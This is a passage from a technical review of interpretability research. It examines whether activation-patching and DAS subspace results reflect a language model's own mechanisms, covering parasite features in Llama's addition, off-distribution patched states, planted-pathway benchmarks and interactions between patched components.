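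Another example used reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The map learned to make Llama's verdict depend on whether the subject was entertainment or food, rather than on the adjectives. On nouns and adjectives absent from training, swapping the topic multiplied the odds of the target verdict by 37. Testing on new words exposes many overfitted directions, but it didn't expose this one. The patch was not entirely clean, because swapping between two subjects of the same kind also changed the odds by a factor of about 4.

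The most direct control for the carry kept the same inputs but required the swap to move the answer by a whole number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Each number had its own newly trained map, as in the "dog" and "give" control in CausalGym, and every map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Llama presumably has no variable that adds 7 whenever the units exceed 9, so a similar accuracy for 10 is weak evidence of a carry variable. The control shows how much the method can fit, and the map for 10 needs to be examined separately.

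### What lies in the learned plane

Sutter and colleagues examined the maps by moving states to points across the learned plane. For each point, they set the two coordinates of a random test prompt's state to that point and recorded how the output changed. They used the layers where the maps worked best, layer 20 for the carry and layer 4 for gender.

In both cases the two classes of prompts were separated along one diagonal of the plane and the output changed along the other, so the discriminative and steering directions were at right angles. All the original prompts, with or without a carry, lay in a central region where moving the state didn't change the answer. The answer was ten higher on one side of this region and ten lower on the other.

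For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on real subject-verb agreement. Singular prompts lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produces plural ones, so the same direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output.

The right angle alone is not quite decisive, because the plots show the plane after the linear map, which can change angles. But no linear map can change which prompts lie in which region. The straight path from one class to the other crosses the boundary between the outputs in the plot for number agreement, but not in the plot for the carry. So if we copy *both* coordinates from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, the state should land among the prompts without a carry, and the answer should stay at 91. Copying only the first coordinate gives 81 because it takes the state to a corner of the plane where neither class of prompts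 lies. Makelov and colleagues had found the same pattern in GPT-2, where patching more of the hidden layer removed most of the effect.

### Removing the plane

Llama can add almost perfectly without this plane. Sutter and colleagues removed it from the state at layer 20 and let the later layers continue, and accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing each of ten random planes instead gave an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points, so the learned plane may contribute slightly more than a random one. If Llama used the plane to decide whether to carry, accuracy should have fallen much further. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 need a carry, so a model that always carried or never carried would get roughly half of all sums wrong.

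This test can't be applied to gender and verbs, since there is no correct behaviour to damage. Other subspaces do pass it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a language model tracks the number of characters in a line to break the line in the right place. The subspace for the character count was needed for this behaviour, since removing it did substantial damage only where the next token was a line break. It could also control the behaviour, since moving the state within a six-dimensional subspace changed where the model broke the line.

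Removing a part can underestimate what it does, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, because networks often compensate for damage. A part can therefore matter in the intact network even if the output survives its removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that after they disabled one attention layer, another attention layer had a larger effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation when they removed individual attention heads in several models.

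Compensation seems unlikely to explain the whole result. Rushing and Nanda describe it as imperfect and noisy, whereas here it would have to restore nearly every answer. Both studies also removed whole heads or layers, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether the effect occurs for single features. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main components for a task and then looks for others that have become important. Using this procedure after removing the plane could reveal a backup for the carry.

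Llama might also hold the same information along other directions from the start, in which case nothing needs to compensate. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests for this by removing a probe's direction, training a new probe on what remains, and repeating until no linear probe beats chance. In small models, removing all the collected directions together caused a relative loss of 78–98% in nine of ten cases, while removing random subspaces of the same size caused a loss of at most 4%. Removing single directions had suggested that the models didn't depend on the information. Sutter and colleagues removed only the plane that their map had found. Their result is strong evidence that Llama doesn't depend on that plane, but it doesn't show whether Llama depends on carry information held along other directions.

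### An illusion without a null space

Makelov and colleagues' illusory direction combined a disconnected direction with a dormant one, but parasite features need neither. Pythia uses a subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", so the gender direction need not lie in any null space. Ordinary plural subjects can move the state along the direction that controls the verb, so that direction need not be dormant. Tanyel and Ayvaz also distinguish a direction at right angles to the gradient, along which small movements have no effect, from a disconnected direction as Makelov and colleagues define it, along which no movement, however large, changes the output.

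Removing the null-space part of a direction therefore doesn't reliably detect a parasite feature. Searching in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues advised, isn't enough either, because Sutter and colleagues found all their examples there.

The wider definition also changes the argument with Wu and colleagues, who replied to Makelov and colleagues that a natural representation may lie partly in a null space. That is true, but it doesn't address the objection to the gender and verb patch, which is that the patch connects two things the model keeps separate. Wu and colleagues' suggestion that such patches reveal latent causal structure is also less attractive here, because that structure would have to include a rule linking women to plural verbs and nine rules for adding the wrong number.

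Defining when two directions are unrelated is difficult. Sutter and colleagues admit that they use the idea informally. They offer two conditions and consider either one generally sufficient. The first is that the directions concern unrelated features of the training data, so a competent model should process them separately. The second is that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the point at which the steering direction changes the output.

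Gender and verb number clearly meet the first condition. The carry does not, because whether the units digits sum to more than 9 determines the tens digit. The conclusion about the carry therefore depends on the second condition, and is supported by the plot, the removal test and the control with other numbers. Together these are good evidence against the learned plane, but all three come from layer 20.

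### Where a real carry could still be

Layer 20 may be too late to look, because Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B combines the two numbers in layer 18. A record of the carry at layer 20 could be left over from that calculation. It would then separate the inputs without influencing the answer, even if the model had used the carry in layer 18. Sutter and colleagues' map also worked at other layers, but they did not plot or remove the planes it found there. They say that a parasite feature doesn't rule out a real one in another form.

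Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest such a form in *The Shape of Addition*. They studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. In the final layer, states varied smoothly with a *carry potential*, the amount that the digits further right contribute before rounding down. For example, a potential of 1.51 means a carry of 1. Mistakes were most common when the potential was close to a whole number. This evidence comes from plots and probes, so it doesn't establish that the model computes with the potential.

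If Llama worked this way, the benchmark could miss it. In a two-digit sum, the potential is the sum of the units divided by ten, so it is 1.1 for 27 + 64 and 0.9 for 18 + 11. Suppose a model derived both the carry and the last digit from this one number. Replacing 1.1 with 0.9 while it computed 27 + 64 would make it answer 89, because 20 + 60 + 9 = 89. The benchmark's correct answer is 81, so the swap would be scored as a failure even though the subspace contained all the information needed to determine the carry.

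There is some evidence that Llama models handle the units digit and the carry separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, identified groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B that control single digits of a three-digit answer. They copied the units group from 347 + 415, which needs a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. The probability of 572 rose much more than the probability of 582, which includes the carry, so the units digit changed but the carry mostly didn't transfer. However, they selected the neurons using only problems without carries, so the group may have lacked the neurons that pass a carry on.

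## Planted pathways: checking whether a successful patch used the model's own mechanism

The patch for the carry worked by moving Llama's state to a corner of the learned plane where no real prompt lies. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often patches create such off-distribution states and when these states undermine a conclusion about the model.

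### Why patched states are often unnatural

A patch combines part of one state with the rest of another, which can create a state that no input produces. Suppose the states for one class fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. If the source is (1, 0) and the base is (0, 1), copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that such swaps always stay inside a set of states only if the set contains every combination of its coordinates' values. The AND network's square of states meets this condition, but a ring of weekday states doesn't.

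Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in language models. They added differences of class means to states in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and, separately, replaced states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. They also repeated the price-bracket experiment in Alpaca with Boundless DAS. They compared altered and natural states using the earth mover's distance, roughly how far one cloud of points has to move to match another. All three methods produced states farther from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural states was. They stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

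### Harmless and pernicious divergence

They call a departure from natural states *harmless* if it makes no difference to the computation under study. Suppose some inputs give the state (3, 3), others give (1, 1), and later layers use only the sign of the second coordinate. Copying the second coordinate of (1, 1) into (3, 3) gives (3, 1). No input produces this state, but its second coordinate is still positive, so the later layers respond as before.

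A departure is *pernicious* if it produces the expected answer through a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues' example is a network with three hidden units that answers "A" when the sum of the units is positive. Its states are

- (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A,
- (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B.

The third unit computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ − *x*₄ and sets negative results to zero, so it outputs zero for all four states. Adding the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit rises to 0.5 while the other two stay at zero, so the network outputs "A" through a unit that no real member of class A activates.

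Adding the same vector to the second B state also gives "A", but the hidden units then hold exactly the values they have for the real A state (1, 0, 1, 0). The vector therefore works through a hidden pathway on the first input and through the usual one on the second, yet both count equally as successes in an accuracy score. Grant and colleagues point out that moving the first patched state to the nearest mixture of real A states makes the patch fail. The same correction also makes the second patch fail, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases either.

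A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, the third unit also pushes the output towards a third answer, "C". The first patched state still gives "A" on its own, but a context signal of strength 1 changes the answer to "C". The same signal would not do this for any of the natural states. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far patches move states from the natural distribution and testing the patches in several contexts. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, follows this advice. Its patches moved the state by 1.5–3.6% of its length at an early layer and 5.3–14.3% at a later one.

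Whether a departure matters depends on the claim, since a hidden pathway isn't a problem if the experimenter only wants to control the output.

### Training the patch to stay near natural states

Grant and colleagues propose adding a *counterfactual latent loss* to DAS. For each training pair, the experimenter finds natural inputs whose high-level variables have the values that the patch should produce, and averages their states to get a target *h\**. The extra loss for a patched state *h* is

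½‖*h* − *h\**‖² − ½ cos(*h*, *h\**),

where the cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. In the Alpaca experiment, a small weight on this loss brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering the interchange accuracy.

They also tried a version that compares only the learned subspaces and doesn't use the network's output. On simulated states from ten classes, it reduced the earth mover's distance along the relevant features from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. It also transferred better to classes with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, alignments that produced less natural states during training tended to do worse on unfamiliar classes.

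This loss penalises both harmless and pernicious departures, and a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues did not resolve how to distinguish harmless departures from pernicious ones.

### Pathways that an experimenter can switch off

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches used the wrong mechanism, so a proposed test can't be checked against known cases. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created known cases by building pathways that let a patch succeed through the wrong mechanism into four language models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 Small and the Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. The tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that".

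Each planted unit takes a reading along a direction *u* in the input *x* to a later MLP, at the last token, and computes

max(0, *u* · *x* − *b*).

Liu and Chen set the threshold *b* slightly above the largest reading on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is zero unless a patch pushes the reading past *b*. For most kinds of pathway, exceeding the threshold by one standard deviation of the normal readings changes the logit difference by about 3. Each modified model has 24 such units. Half use directions along which normal inputs vary a lot, and half use directions along which they hardly vary, as in Makelov and colleagues' illusion.

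The pathways come in four kinds:

- *Silent* pathways are new units that write directly to the scores for output words.
- *Hijack* pathways add input to one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- *Distributed* pathways spread this input over 64 existing neurons.
- *In-range* pathways spread it over 128 neurons but keep each neuron within its normal range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

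Liu and Chen ran each patch with the planted pathways on and then off. They counted a successful patch as using the wrong mechanism if it no longer gave the intended answer with the pathways off. They tested 1,405,500 patches in 928 configurations, including some without planted pathways. The patches ranged from whole-state copies to DAS directions and deliberately exaggerated steps.

### Distance at the patched place is a poor guide

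Liu and Chen tested whether wrong-mechanism successes can be detected by how far the patched state lies from natural ones. They measured its distance to the nearest natural state and to a flat surface fitted through its natural neighbours. They scored each measure by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success lies farther away than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. Both measures did worse than guessing on the pronoun task, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46, and neither scored above 0.62 on either task.

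Scores below 0.5 mean that successes through planted pathways tended to lie *closer* to natural states. Liu and Chen suggest that many pathways push towards the expected answer, so a small, ordinary-looking change can change the decision, while a genuine success may need a larger one. When unsuccessful patches were included, the same distances were better at identifying patches that relied mainly on a pathway, scoring 0.53 to 0.84, so they are least useful for interpreting a successful patch.

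Distance also does not distinguish harmless departures from pernicious ones. In a small artificial network, distance thresholds that caught 90% of the pernicious cases also flagged 93–100% of the harmless ones.

These results cast doubt on the rule in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score other models' answers. The rule classifies a patch as pernicious if the patch has at least 10% of the original effect and the patched state is far enough from normal by the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much states normally vary in each direction. Patches that change the answer will usually meet the first condition, so their classification usually depends on the distance. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, a version of that distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82.

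### Holding later neurons to their normal ranges

Liu and Chen's alternative looks at what happens after the patch. For every MLP neuron at the last token in the later layers they examined, they recorded the range of activations on natural inputs that produce the same answer as the patched run. They then repeated the patched run, pulling any neuron outside its range back to the nearest limit. The score is

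(margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical natural margin,

where the margin is the logit difference in favour of the patched run's answer. If clamping lowers it from 4 to 1 and natural inputs typically give 3, the score is 1. The patched answer then depends on unusual activity for as much support as an ordinary answer has in total.

For silent, hijack and distributed pathways, this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model and task. The scores are high partly by design, because these pathways push individual neurons out of range and clamping reverses exactly that. For silent pathways, clamping sets the planted units to zero, which is almost the same operation that defines the right answer. Liu and Chen treat these scores as a basic check that the method works.

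In-range pathways are the harder test. Suppose two neurons each vary between 0 and 1 on natural inputs but are never both high. A patch that sets both to 1 keeps each within its range, so clamping changes nothing. On these pathways, the score fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2, it was 0.94 for verbs but 0.54 for pronouns.

A variant first moves each layer's activations to a flat region fitted through similar natural activations, which can remove unusual combinations. This raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and for verbs in Qwen. It didn't help with pronouns in Qwen, where the score was 0.48, and the score for pronouns in GPT-2 was only 0.57.

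### How readily DAS uses a planted pathway

On the benchmark, Liu and Chen also trained DAS directions with the planted pathways present, so gradient descent could use either a genuine route or a planted one. The table gives the percentage of successful DAS patches that owed more than half their margin to planted pathways. "Visible" covers the silent, hijack and distributed kinds.

| Model | Pronouns, visible | Pronouns, in-range | Verbs, visible | Verbs, in-range |
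|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95 | 17 | 0.2–7 | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 16 | 17–26 | 18 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 6 | 46–47 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 25 | 47–76 | 38 |

On the pronoun task, DAS mostly found the planted pathway. In GPT-2, its success rate was 87–91% with visible pathways but 68% with in-range ones, which it seldom used. A researcher choosing directions by success rate would therefore have picked those that least explained the model's own behaviour. The verb results in GPT-2 are much better, which Liu and Chen attribute to the model's strong natural signal for number.

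They also prevented DAS from using the 32 leading principal components of the patched state or the direction it had learned in the unmodified model. This restricted search still succeeded on 8–26% of pronoun examples with visible pathways, mostly through planted pathways. On verbs in the Pythia models, planted pathways accounted for only about 20–51% of successes, probably because the genuine number signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

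Adding a penalty to the training loss greatly reduced the problem in GPT-2. The penalty grows as later MLP activations move away from the subspace that natural inputs with the intended answer occupy, whereas Grant and colleagues' loss keeps the patched state itself close to natural ones. For pronouns with visible pathways, the penalty cut the share of successes that used those pathways from 98.5–100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Ordinary DAS could therefore have used the model's own mechanism, but it found an easier route.

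The penalty didn't fix the restricted search. It made successes less frequent, but planted pathways still supplied 92–100% of the remaining successes with visible pathways. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only in GPT-2, with the patch in layer 2 and the pathways in layer 4.

### Do unmodified models contain such pathways?

Planted pathways show what DAS can exploit but don't measure how often it does so in practice. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to unmodified models and counted a success as suspect if its score exceeded 1. They added the name task from GPT-2 for every model except Pythia-1.4B. For whole-state patches, mean differences and ordinary DAS directions, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and almost none were in Qwen.

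When the restricted search in Pythia-6.9B excluded only the first principal component and the ordinary DAS direction, it succeeded on 24–33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspect. The simplest explanation is that the model's usable information about gender, number or name position isn't confined to those two directions. This counts against a strict one-direction account, though the ordinary DAS direction may have been an imperfect estimate of the right one.

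In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, about 30% of the successes on verb agreement were suspect (49 of 154 with one principal component excluded, and 47 of 155 with four). On pronouns, 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 were suspect. All the suspect cases came from patches at the last token in layer 20. The restricted search succeeded on only 6% of verb examples, so suspect cases make up about 2% of the verb examples it tried. They involved neurons that are normally active but went beyond their usual range, much as in the hijack pathways. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because without planted pathways there is no way to confirm that the model used the wrong mechanism. Later layers may also react to the clamping itself, which could inflate the score.

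The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways this test can detect. In models with planted pathways, the test at the same threshold caught 80–94% of the successes that used the wrong mechanism through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that did so through in-range pathways. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss changes that act through attention or other tokens. This is a serious gap because Tanyel and Ayvaz traced more than half of the DAS excess inside their models to altered attention.

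A parasite feature could also pass the test. In Sutter and colleagues' gender and verb example, ordinary plural subjects also move the state along the steering direction, so later neurons may behave after the patch as they do after a real plural subject.

Individual results in the benchmark can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different GPU, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, so their averages over many configurations are much more reliable.

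### What patching one place at a time can miss

Even a patch that uses only the model's own mechanism gives limited evidence if it changes one location in the model at a time. Kadu and colleagues showed in November 2026 that some interactions between locations do not affect the results of any such experiment.

Suppose component A feeds component B, and B copies it. Write *a* and *b* for their outputs, both 0 for the base input. Patching A to 1 makes B recompute, which gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. Patching B to 1 leaves A alone, which gives *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. Every patch of a single component therefore leaves either *a* = *b* or *a* = 0, and in both cases *a*(*b* − *a*) is zero. Two hypotheses about the model's score,

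*b* and *b* + 5*a*(*b* − *a*),

fit all these experiments equally well. But if the experimenter sets A to 1 and holds B at 0, the first predicts a score of 0 and the second predicts −5.

The problem grows with the number of components. A cubic formula in two variables has ten coefficients. When straight-line relationships connect the components, patching them one at a time determines at most seven independent combinations of the coefficients. The remaining 30.0% of the formula's dimensions are undetectable, and with five components this share rises to 71.4%.

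Connections in real models aren't exactly straight lines, so patching one place at a time gives weak evidence rather than none. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs in GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Patching one place at a time could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic formulas they considered. But in 171 runs, the mean square of the interaction they predicted from the connection was more than ten times larger on the states that joint patching reached.

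They measured the interaction between S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads directly in GPT-2's name circuit, with the Name Mover's output fixed. The interaction was small on average, but the largest change within a typical run was 17.4% of the Name Mover's typical effect. A cubic formula fitted to the single-place results predicted the interaction badly, with a typical error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting no interaction.

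Other interactions in this circuit are much larger. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary prompts with altered versions in which no name is repeated. Copying one Name Mover's output from the ordinary run into the altered run raised the logit difference by 2.58, but copying its output from the altered run into the ordinary run lowered it by only 0.29. The sizes differ because the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 drop from replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit.

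These findings are compatible with the small interaction that Kadu and colleagues measured, because that interaction was between the outputs of two particular heads, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how one head's effect depends on everything else that changes with the prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that such interactions shrink when the two prompts are very similar. For subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, the two directions of patching ranked GPT-2's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996, compared with 0.51 for the name task with new names.

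Closely matched prompts, which most subspace experiments use, therefore reduce the problem but don't test for interactions. To test for them, an experimenter can patch a subspace at each of two places in the same run, then repeat the run with one of the two subspaces held at its base value. Kadu and colleagues needed two extra measurements of this kind for each combination they tested.
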